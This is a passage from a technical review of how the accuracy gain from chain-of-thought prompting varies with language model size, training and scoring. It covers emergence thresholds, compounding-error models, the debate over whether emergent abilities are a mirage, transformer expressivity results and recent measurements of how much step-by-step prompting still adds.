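Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, made the same comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, with three examples per task. Ariel and colleagues summarize the result as a gain that grew with scale and was zero or negative for OpenAI's smaller instruction-trained GPT-3 models. The pattern therefore also appeared outside arithmetic.

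A related method, self-consistency, also raised accuracy more in larger models. It has the model write several solutions to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and takes the most common answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), voting over 40 solutions raised accuracy on arithmetic by 3 to 6 points in UL2 and by 9 to 23 points in LaMDA 137B and GPT-3. These gains are measured against a single step-by-step solution, so they come on top of the gain from reasoning. For UL2, voting added more than the reasoning itself, which had added 0.3 to 3.1 points on the five arithmetic benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used.

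### Emergent techniques

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They also apply the term to any technique that brings no improvement, or does harm, until the model is large enough. They always compare a model using the technique with the same model without it.

They also listed the scale at which each technique began to help. These are the entries closest to step-by-step prompting.

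| Technique | Model series | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples, math word problems | LaMDA | 68 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Worked examples, StrategyQA | PaLM | 62 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Bare instruction | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Self-consistency | LaMDA | 68 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Each entry is the smallest model that showed a benefit in one series, so it is an upper limit on the threshold. The next smaller LaMDA model had 8 billion parameters, so the benefit on word problems could have begun anywhere between 8 and 68 billion. The entry for self-consistency does not apply to other series, since self-consistency already helped UL2 at 20 billion.

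Whether a technique counts as emergent also depends on the task and on which models researchers have tested. On the sports questions, step-by-step prompting did not count as emergent in PaLM, because the smallest PaLM model already gained 20 points. A smaller model might have gained nothing, in which case the technique would have counted as emergent.

### Small models since 2022

Small models now gain a lot from step-by-step prompting on the benchmarks where they once gained nothing. Ariel and colleagues tested three models that Mistral released together in December 2025. They used the same bare instruction as Kojima and colleagues and measured the gain against the forced baseline.

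| Model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K, direct (%) | GSM8K, step by step (%) | GSM8K gain (points) | MATH-500 gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8.9 | 23.9 | 93.2 | 69.3 | 59.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 13.9 | 29.1 | 94.2 | 65.1 | 57.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 55.5 | 96.4 | 40.9 | 46.5 |

The instruction that added 0.3 points to PaLM 8B on GSM8K added 69.3 points to a model of about the same size. The choice of baseline hardly matters here, because the three Mistral models almost never reasoned on GSM8K when asked for only the answer. The smallest gained 69.5 points against the requested baseline.

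The other small models in the study show the same pattern. Across the main panel, the median gain over the forced baseline was 58.9 points on GSM8K and 43.6 on MATH-500. Ariel and colleagues also tested the old claim that step-by-step prompting hurts the smallest models. They looked at the smallest model in each of eight series. At most three of the eight lost accuracy, and on some combinations of benchmark and baseline none did. Lei and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B suggest that even smaller models can now use written reasoning.

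From PaLM 8B to PaLM 540B, the gain on GSM8K rose by an average of 6.5 points with each doubling of size, but from Ministral 3 8B to Mistral Large 3 it fell by about 4.5 points per doubling. The small Mistral model already solves nearly all GSM8K problems when it reasons, so a larger one can improve mainly in its direct answers, which shrinks the gain. Step-by-step answers have more room to improve on MATH-500, but direct answers still improved more with size (from 22.1% to 43.9%) than step-by-step answers did (from 81.5% to 90.4%). Not every recent series behaves this way, and in the eight series, whether the gain rose or fell with size often depended on the baseline.

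Larger models still outperform smaller ones when both use reasoning. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning models on mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Qwen3-32B outperformed Qwen3-8B by 6.4% on average, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B outperformed GPT-OSS-20B by 7.4%. These figures don't include direct answers, so they can't be used to calculate the gain from reasoning. They suggest that in current series, having a few times more parameters moderately improves reasoning, whereas in 2022 it could determine whether written reasoning worked at all.

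### What moved the threshold

Training on written steps can make very small models benefit from them. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained LaMDA models to write out intermediate results before giving the sum of two eight-digit numbers (*Show Your Work*, 2021, cited by Wei, Tay and colleagues). This began to help at about 40 million parameters, roughly 1,700 times fewer than in the smallest LaMDA model that gained from worked examples on word problems. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model, trained on full solutions to GSM8K problems, is a less extreme case.

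In both experiments, the researchers trained the model on the task they then tested. Current models get much broader training, and many developers now train them to reason in writing. This training probably explains much of why a model with 9 billion parameters can reach a right answer when prompted with "Let's think step by step". That is an inference, because developers seldom publish enough about their training data to check it.

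Further training also changed the gain in models of the same size. In the MultiArith table above, the bare instruction added 15.7 points to the original GPT-3 175B, 39.8 to text-davinci-001 and 61.0 to text-davinci-002. (OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the last two, but researchers generally assumed 175 billion parameters.) With worked examples, text-davinci-001 gained 22.8 points, less than the original model's 36.2. The first round of further training therefore seems to have increased the gain from the bare instruction but not from worked examples. At the time, such training was not enough by itself to make the instruction help small models. The smaller text-curie-001 scored 4.3% without the instruction and 3.3% with it.

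Developers also train small models on far more text than they used to. LaMDA 68B and PaLM 62B are close in size, but Google used more than twice as much compute to train the PaLM model, and on GSM8K it gained 20.3 points against LaMDA's 2.5. The trend has gone much further since. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Ariel and colleagues' panel, on about 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

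6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

That is over twice the compute of GPT-3 175B, and well above the training compute at which step-by-step prompting began to help in 2022. A gain in such a small model therefore shows that the threshold has fallen in parameters, but not necessarily in compute.

Data quality and model design matter too. PaLM 62B has fewer parameters than LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B and used less compute, but it did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the other two were close to guessing. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest that PaLM's larger share of code and multilingual text may have helped, along with changes to its architecture such as splitting numbers into single digits. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference between model series in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. According to Ariel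 and colleagues' summary, Microsoft's Phi models began to benefit from step-by-step prompting earlier than others, but their gain then grew more slowly.

Each of these comparisons changes more than one thing at once, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed. This makes parameter count a poor measure for predicting the next generation's threshold from the current one. Training compute is somewhat better, but it also misses improvements in the data and in later training.

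### Locating a threshold in a series of models

The evaluator should start with models that differ as little as possible except in size, and fix the benchmark, prompts and baseline before testing. Even models released together can differ in other ways. In the series that Ariel and colleagues extended, the architecture, the share of parameters in use and the numerical precision could all change from one size to the next. They had only one model at each size, so they did not estimate a trend for the larger models.

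**Measuring each gain.** Let b be the number of questions that a model gets right only with step-by-step prompting, and c the number that it gets right only when it answers directly. With n questions in total,

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n.

The standard error is the typical size of the error in the gain due to testing a limited set of questions. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain. Multiplying the gain, the standard error and the ends of the interval by 100 converts them to percentage points.

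Small losses like those of 2022 should be compared with their standard errors. PaLM 8B answered about 65 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions correctly with direct prompting and 54 with step-by-step prompting. If few questions were in both groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, as large as the loss, so PaLM 8B may not have lost anything. LaMDA 8B and GPT-3 6.7B each lost 1.6 points, which is more than two standard errors. Those losses are less likely to be chance, though they may partly come from unreadable answers. The evaluator should therefore count unreadable answers separately under both prompts.

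Questions are not the only source of error, because another wording of the prompt may give another gain. To allow for this, Ariel and colleagues put an interval around the smallest model's gain with a method called the jackknife. It leaves out one template at a time and recalculates the average gain. If there are T templates, and g₍ₜ₎ is the average gain without template t, then

standard error = √( (T − 1)/T × Σ (g₍ₜ₎ − ḡ)² ),

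where ḡ is the mean of the T recalculated gains.

Two neighboring model sizes in a series bracket the threshold. The lower end is the largest model without a clear gain, meaning that the interval for its gain includes zero or lies below it. The upper end is the next larger model. On GSM8K in 2022, the brackets were 8 to 62 billion parameters for PaLM, 8 to 68 billion for LaMDA and 6.7 to 175 billion for GPT-3.

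Getting a single number out of a bracket takes an assumption about what happens inside it. The simplest is that the gain rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size. If a model with N₁ parameters has gain g₁ and a larger one with N₂ parameters has gain g₂, the gain reaches a chosen level d at

N = N₁ × (N₂ / N₁)^( (d − g₁) / (g₂ − g₁) ).

Setting d to zero gives the threshold. An evaluator who cares about practical value can set d higher, for example to 5 points, because written reasoning takes time and costs money. The formula gives these sizes for the 2022 results on GSM8K.

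| Series | Bracket (billions) | Gain reaches 0 (billions) | Gain reaches 5 points (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM | 8 to 62 | 8.6 | 14 |
| LaMDA | 8 to 68 | 18 | 95 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 to 175 | 7.9 | 13 |

For LaMDA, the gain reaches 5 points only between the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, so the last column uses that pair.

All three estimates of the threshold are far below 100 billion parameters, but they depend almost entirely on the straight line. If PaLM's gain had stayed at zero up to 50 billion parameters and then risen sharply, the measured points would be the same. The 2022 data support little more than the brackets, since a threshold at 10 billion parameters fits them as well as one at 60 billion.

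Testing on more questions makes the estimate of each model's gain more precise, but it can't show what happens between two model sizes. For that, the evaluator has to test another model, ideally near the middle of the bracket on a logarithmic scale. PaLM's bracket runs from 8 to 62 billion parameters, so the midpoint is √(8 × 62), or about 22 billion. If a model of that size had shown a clear gain, the bracket would have shrunk to between 8 and 22 billion.

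To estimate the uncertainty in the threshold, the evaluator can draw new sets of questions and templates at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculate all the gains and the threshold each time. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form an interval for the threshold. In some rounds the gain may already be positive in the smallest model, or not yet positive in the largest. These rounds should be counted as "below the smallest size" or "above the largest", because dropping them would make the interval look too narrow. The interval still depends on assuming a straight line between sizes, so any report should give the bracket alongside it.

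The gain can also change sign more than once. On SVAMP, PaLM gained 1.7 points at 8 billion parameters, lost 1.5 at 62 billion and gained 9.6 at 540 billion. The two small changes may well be due to chance. In such a case the safest figure to report is the size above which every tested model gains.

Results from different model series should stay separate. The 5-point thresholds for PaLM and LaMDA differ by a factor of about seven, so their average would not describe either series. The spread between series is also a better guide to the threshold of a new series than the interval from any single series.

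In many current series, even the smallest model gains on the older benchmarks, so the results don't bracket the threshold. The Mistral results show only that the threshold on GSM8K is below 8.9 billion parameters for that series, and finding it would require testing smaller models. On other tasks, even the largest model may not gain. Ariel and colleagues report that *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy on a task about artificial grammars, and lowered it more in strong models than in the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. If a series shows losses that grow with capability, the evaluator has no reason to assume that a threshold lies just beyond the largest model.

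## Why the gain can appear suddenly as models improve

In the LaMDA series, step-by-step prompting halved accuracy on GSM8K at 8 billion parameters and more than doubled it at 137 billion. Researchers have proposed several explanations for changes like this, and more than one can be right. They matter for forecasting because each identifies something that may already be improving in weaker models before the gain starts to grow.

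### Errors that compound

Suppose a problem takes k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the answer. If the steps are independent of each other,

accuracy = pᵏ.

| Chance of getting a step right (p) | Accuracy, 2 steps (%) | Accuracy, 4 steps (%) | Accuracy, 8 steps (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 16.0 | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 49.0 | 24.0 | 5.8 |
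| 0.9 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 43.0 |
| 0.95 | 90.3 | 81.5 | 66.3 |

On a four-step problem, raising p from 0.4 to 0.5 adds less than 4 points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds almost 42. A series of models can therefore improve steadily at single steps while accuracy on whole problems barely rises at first and then rises quickly.

The same formula gives one reason why weak models can do worse with steps than without. If d is the accuracy of direct answers, the gain is pᵏ − d, which is positive only when p is above d^(1/k). For a model that gets 5% of four-step problems right directly, perhaps by recognizing familiar ones, writing out the steps helps only if p is above 0.47. If the problems are multiple choice with four options, so that guessing gives 25%, p must be above 0.71. A model that goes wrong partway can still pick the right option by luck, so the loss should be smaller than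 the formula implies. This doesn't apply when the model never reaches a readable answer, which was common in the small models of 2022. Jason Wei gives a similar explanation in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that small models can't sustain long chains of reasoning and end up confusing themselves.

If every GSM8K problem took four steps, the step-by-step scores of the five LaMDA models would imply values of p of 0.25, 0.37, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.61, from the smallest model to the largest. These values rise fairly steadily, although the scores themselves stayed below 2% up to 8 billion parameters. But the values are just the scores on a different scale, so they show only that compounding could explain the pattern.

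Comparing short problems with longer ones is a better test. MAWPS, a collection of arithmetic word problems, includes MultiArith and SingleOp, a subset whose problems take only one operation. Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting lowered PaLM 62B's score on SingleOp from 87.9% to 85.6% but raised its score on MultiArith from 7.3% to 73.7%. If a MultiArith problem took two steps, each as hard as a SingleOp problem, the step-by-step score on MultiArith would be the square of the one on SingleOp.

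| PaLM parameters (billions) | SingleOp, step by step (%) | MultiArith, predicted (%) | MultiArith, step by step (%) | MultiArith, direct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 46.6 | 21.7 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| 62 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 7.3 |
| 540 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 42.2 |

The prediction is roughly right for PaLM's written solutions, though less so for other models. LaMDA 68B, for example, scored 32.4% where the formula gives 16.6%. When answering directly, PaLM 62B solved 87.9% of the one-step problems, so two such steps in a row should succeed about 77% of the time, but it solved only 7.3% of the MultiArith problems directly. Compounding therefore describes the written solutions fairly well but doesn't explain why the direct answers are so weak.

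The formula also assumes that p stays the same as problems get longer. This assumption failed on the task of joining the last letters of the words in a name. The examples in the prompt were two-word names, and PaLM 62B got about 85% of two-word names right. That implies a success rate of 0.92 per letter and a score of about 72% on four-word names, but the model scored 13.4%.

Independence is unrealistic too, because some problems are harder than others at every step. Suppose p is 0.95 on half of the problems and 0.45 on the other half. If p were 0.7, the average, on every problem, accuracy on four-step problems would be 24.0%, but with this mixture it is 42.8%. Mixing easy and hard problems therefore makes the rise in accuracy more gradual.

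The formula also omits self-correction. If a model repairs half of its wrong steps, its effective p rises from 0.7 to 0.85, and its accuracy on four steps rises from 24.0% to 52.2%. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes and catch a larger share of the ones they make, which would make accuracy rise faster than it would from the increase in p alone.

*Where Larger Models Excel* offers some evidence for this. For questions that the larger model of a pair got right much more often over ten attempts, another language model compared both models' solutions and described what the larger one did better. A common theme in these descriptions was that larger models worked out what conditions an answer had to meet, then used them to check intermediate steps and drop unworkable approaches. But the study covered only questions on which the larger model did better, and the comparison prompt included which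 solution was correct. The study can't show how often such checking fails, or whether it caused the better answers.

### Whether the scoring creates the jump

An all-or-nothing score can make gradual progress look sudden. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the share that clear the hurdle rises sharply once their height gets close to a meter.

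Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about language models. They start from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. A model with loss ℓ gives the correct token a probability of about e^(−ℓ), so if an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right,

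accuracy ≈ e^(−Lℓ).

The same compounding formula applies here, with the answer's tokens in place of a solution's steps. For a five-token answer, repeatedly halving the loss has these effects.

| Loss per token | Accuracy (%) | Average number of wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.005 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 28.7 | 1.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by about one each time, while accuracy stays near zero at first and then climbs. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in different tokens are not independent, and use the formula as an approximation.

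"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains can come from the way answers are scored. It used GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. Scoring the same outputs by how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer showed gradual improvement instead. Tests with more questions showed that even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

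This second result matters for any benchmark on which weak models score near zero. On eight-step problems, raising p from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the expected number of right answers on a test the size of GSM8K from about one to about five, which an evaluator could easily mistake for no progress.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, the collection of tasks from which BIG-Bench Hard comes. More than 92% of the jumps that Jason Wei had listed there appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also created jumps in image models by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error was below a cutoff. They claimed only that the choice of measure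 had produced some of the reported emergent abilities, not that language models can't have any.

Their search for jumps could miss some. It used an emergence score, which divides the total range of results by the typical change from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. These results have an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the cutoff, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks on which the jump remains when performance is measured differently, including modular arithmetic and transliteration into phonetic symbols.

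Another objection is that users need the whole answer to be right. Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is of little use. He accepts that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict when exact answers will improve, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In his work with colleagues, loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance, but the improvement in loss did not let them predict the later rise in accuracy. Windows on Theory adds that people often don't know how to split a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it, so they can't measure progress on the parts.

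Some jumps also appear under smooth measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that differ only in their random seed. When tested on adding longer numbers than they were trained on, their results fell into two groups, even when measured by the highest loss on any token of the answer. A series with only one model at each size could therefore show a jump partly by luck. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. These measures describe the text a model writes, so they are weaker evidence about reasoning.

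For step-by-step prompting, the dispute is mostly about how steeply the gain rises. The choice of scale can exaggerate the rise, but converting accuracy to another scale, such as log-odds, can't change which of two scores is higher. LaMDA 8B scored lower with steps than without, and LaMDA 137B scored higher, so the choice of scale can't explain why the gain went from negative to positive.

### A threshold in training loss

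Some researchers look for the threshold in the loss instead of model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion training tokens. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

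On eight of the benchmarks, accuracy improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% on average (geometric mean). Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens of training, stayed close to chance on all four.

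Du and colleagues checked whether scoring caused the flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval. Like accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right option began to rise only once loss fell below about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only toward 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. The early improvement therefore probably came from less confident guessing rather than from knowing more answers. These results are fairly strong evidence against the view that scoring explains every jump, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so errors can't compound across tokens.

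The evidence for step-by-step prompting is weaker. Du and colleagues used worked examples with reasoning on GSM8K, but they scored only exact answers and did not test answers given without reasoning. Their results therefore show where accuracy rises, but not where the gain from step-by-step prompting rises. Compounding could also explain why GSM8K scores were flat before the rise in accuracy.

A threshold in loss can be converted into one in size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss follows roughly

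ℓ(N) = ℓ∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, ℓ∞ is the lowest loss that any model could reach, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If a task needs a loss below η, the model needs at least N₀ × (η − ℓ∞)^(−1/α) parameters. More training text lowers the loss at a given size and so lowers this threshold, which fits the finding that much smaller models now benefit from written steps.

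The value 2.2 doesn't apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public text, correcting for vocabulary. They also note that instruction tuning, which happens after the main round of training, can improve scores on MMLU and GSM8K. A threshold based on loss from that main round wouldn't account for this improvement.

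### What a model can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which put each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations a model can do in sequence, when each needs the previous result, before it writes the next token. If the model writes an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue the calculation with another pass through all the layers.

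*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much written steps add to a transformer's expressive power depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
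| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can decide, and some harder problems |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed set of states it is in. Merrill and Sabharwal show that written steps can carry out longer computations by building a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with one written token for each step of the machine. The construction uses an idealized form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens.

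*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) applies similar reasoning to arithmetic. Some expressions are too long for a transformer to evaluate directly if its number of layers is fixed and its width grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof shows that evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard as evaluating logical formulas. It assumes that evaluating logical formulas of arbitrary length is beyond TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproved.

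Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of constant depth can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can if it writes out T steps. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Three of these probably have to be done in order, such as combining a series of permutations, which is like following a row of cups while someone swaps them repeatedly. On these three tasks, models without written steps needed a great many layers or failed altogether, while models with written steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers. The fourth task, adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division, can be done in parallel, and even shallow models can learn simple versions of it without written steps.

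These theorems help to explain why PaLM 62B could do one operation directly but seldom several. They don't predict the model size at which the gain begins, for a few reasons:

- They concern inputs that grow without limit. GSM8K problems take only a few steps, and large models have dozens of layers, so no theorem rules out direct answers to them.
- They show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.
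- They give even small transformers the power to solve hard problems with enough written steps. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the steps helped shallow models most, which is the opposite of the pattern in 2022.

A task from the 2022 experiments illustrates the first two points. The model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after two people had each either flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA 137B got 49.0% right when it answered directly, no better than guessing, and 99.6% when it wrote out the steps first. PaLM 540B could solve the task directly, so LaMDA's failure must have come from what it had learned, not from a limit on what transformers can compute.

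With many flips, this becomes the parity problem of telling whether a count is odd or even. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes parity as provably beyond transformers at any scale, while Li and colleagues classify it as solvable in one pass. The results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how precisely the model can store numbers.

The theorems are more useful for predicting which tasks will keep showing a gain. If a task needs a long series of dependent operations, better training can improve direct answers only up to a point, while writing out more steps can let the model continue the calculation. That fits recent results in which even small models gain tens of points on mathematics over the forced baseline.

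### What the written steps contribute

Written steps give a model more computation, but they also contain useful intermediate results and may help the model access relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects by changing the worked examples. In one version, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. In another, it wrote only dots, as many as the equation had characters. In a third, it gave its reasoning after the answer. These are the results for LaMDA 137B.

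| What the model writes | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | MAWPS (%) | Coin flips (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| Dots, then the answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then the reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Equation, then the answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | not tested |
| Full steps, then the answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 99.6 |

Having the model write dots instead of reasoning steps gave it extra tokens to compute with, but didn't help. Putting the reasoning after the answer hardly helped either, so examples that contain reasoning are not enough unless the model writes its steps before it answers.

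Equations alone brought most of the gain on SVAMP and about half of it on MAWPS, where many problems are short, but none on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation without first working through the wording. In their example, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of table tennis and 25% more in the second 20. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". This is the wrong equation for the question, though it happens to equal 9, the right answer, and LaMDA also got the arithmetic wrong.

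Of 50 wrong GSM8K solutions by LaMDA 137B, 46% were almost correct, with one slip such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. If LaMDA had avoided all such slips, its accuracy would have risen from 14.3% to about 54%, close to PaLM 540B's score. Adding a calculator, which fixes only the arithmetic, raised LaMDA's accuracy to 17.8%.

Of 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B, 20 had errors of understanding, 18 had missing steps and 7 had other errors, such as repetition. PaLM 540B fixed many errors of all three kinds. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6.

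The missing steps fit the compounding explanation, since the rest of the solution was already right. But the analysis was small and covered only problems the smaller model had failed on, so a better model was bound to fix some. It also didn't count problems that only the smaller model got right.

### Filler tokens in newer models

The result with dots no longer holds for all models. In tests from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% of 907 mostly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler before the answer. Using repeated dots or meaningless Latin text as filler worked about as well, as did repeating the problem. Telling the model that the filler was a distraction made no real difference.

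With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the same model solved 90.6% of the problems. Filler added about 6 points, compared with 45 for full reasoning, so the content of the steps matters far more than the extra tokens.

Filler can't carry an intermediate result from one pass to the next, because its text is fixed in advance. It gives the model room for more parallel calculations but doesn't allow a longer series of dependent ones. How models learned to use that room is unclear. The benefit of repeating the problem seemed to appear fairly sharply as capability increased, and Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to show it measurably. A forecaster who had tested only the models of 2022 would have concluded that extra tokens without content are useless.

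### What to measure below the threshold

If errors compound, single steps should improve before whole solutions do. An evaluator can sort problems by the number of steps they take, give the model a correct solution up to some point, and check whether it gets the next step right. Multiplying these success rates gives a predicted accuracy for whole solutions. If real accuracy is higher, the model may be correcting its own errors, or the problems may vary a lot in difficulty. If direct answers score 20% on four-step problems, the predicted gain starts when per-step accuracy p reaches about 0.67, since 0.67⁴ ≈ 0.20. A series of models in which p has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 may therefore be close to the threshold.

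Given the argument about scoring, success rates near zero should be measured more finely. Sampling 20 solutions to each GSM8K question gives 26,380 attempts, so a model with a 0.07% success rate would get about 18 right answers, compared with one if it tried each question once. Repeated attempts are less informative than new questions, but they can reveal progress that a single attempt would miss. Counting unreadable replies also helps, because a model's score can jump when it starts finishing its solutions, even if its reasoning is no better.

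Each model's loss on one fixed set of public text is worth tracking, along with the probability the model gives to correct answers. If models of different sizes but equal loss perform alike, loss is a better basis for the forecast than size. Flat results among models with high loss are then weak evidence about how models with lower loss will perform.

To use the theorems, an evaluator can measure how quickly direct accuracy falls as problems need more dependent operations. If it collapses after one or two operations, written steps can raise accuracy a lot once the model can carry them out reliably. Reading a sample of wrong solutions helps to judge how close the model is to that point. A growing share with only one error suggests that the accuracy of whole answers may soon improve quickly.

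## Testing how much written reasoning still adds in recent models

Written reasoning can add a lot to a model's accuracy even when the instruction to reason adds nothing. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, solved twice as many competition problems with reasoning as without it, but telling it to "think step by step" would probably have added little more, because it was already doing so. Tests of recent models often merge three separate questions:

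- How much does the instruction to reason add to whatever the model would have done anyway?
- How accurate is the model with no written reasoning at all?
- How much does built-in reasoning add when it is switched on?

The answers change in different directions as models improve, so a forecaster who treats them as one quantity can get the sign of the trend wrong.

### What the instruction adds

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, asking every question 25 times under each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step. They report the following changes in average accuracy.

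| Model | Built-in reasoning | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | yes | 3.1 |
| o3-mini | yes | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | −3.3 |

The other two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have no built-in reasoning and gained between 4.4 and 11.7 points.

The first three gains in this table come close to the value of written reasoning, because GPQA Diamond is multiple choice and models mostly comply when asked for only the answer. The models o3-mini and o4-mini reason before they reply regardless of the prompt, so their gains of about 3 points show only what a request for reasoning adds to the reasoning they already do.

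Meincke and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting is becoming less valuable. In their data, the gain is smaller for models with built-in reasoning than for models without it. Among the five models without it, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, gained the least, so there is no sign that the gain shrinks with capability within that group.

Meincke and colleagues also ran the models without either instruction and without a required answer format. Most models then wrote brief reasoning before answering, and the researchers report that asking these models to think step by step had little effect. The practical risk for users is now that asking for a bare answer can suppress reasoning the model would have done unasked, whereas in 2022 the risk was failing to ask for reasoning.

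Asking each question 25 times also showed that step-by-step prompting can make a model less reliable even when it raises average accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest average gain, yet the share of questions it got right on all 25 attempts fell significantly. That share fell by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and rose by 10.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A small loss of reliability on easy questions is enough to produce such falls. A model that gets a question right 99% of the time gets all 25 attempts right with probability 0.99²⁵, or 78%. At 97% per attempt, the figure is 47%. Written reasoning gives the model many more chances to make a mistake, which may be why it sometimes misses questions it would otherwise answer correctly. This matters for software that runs once per user and must not fail, but much less if the software can take a majority vote over several attempts.

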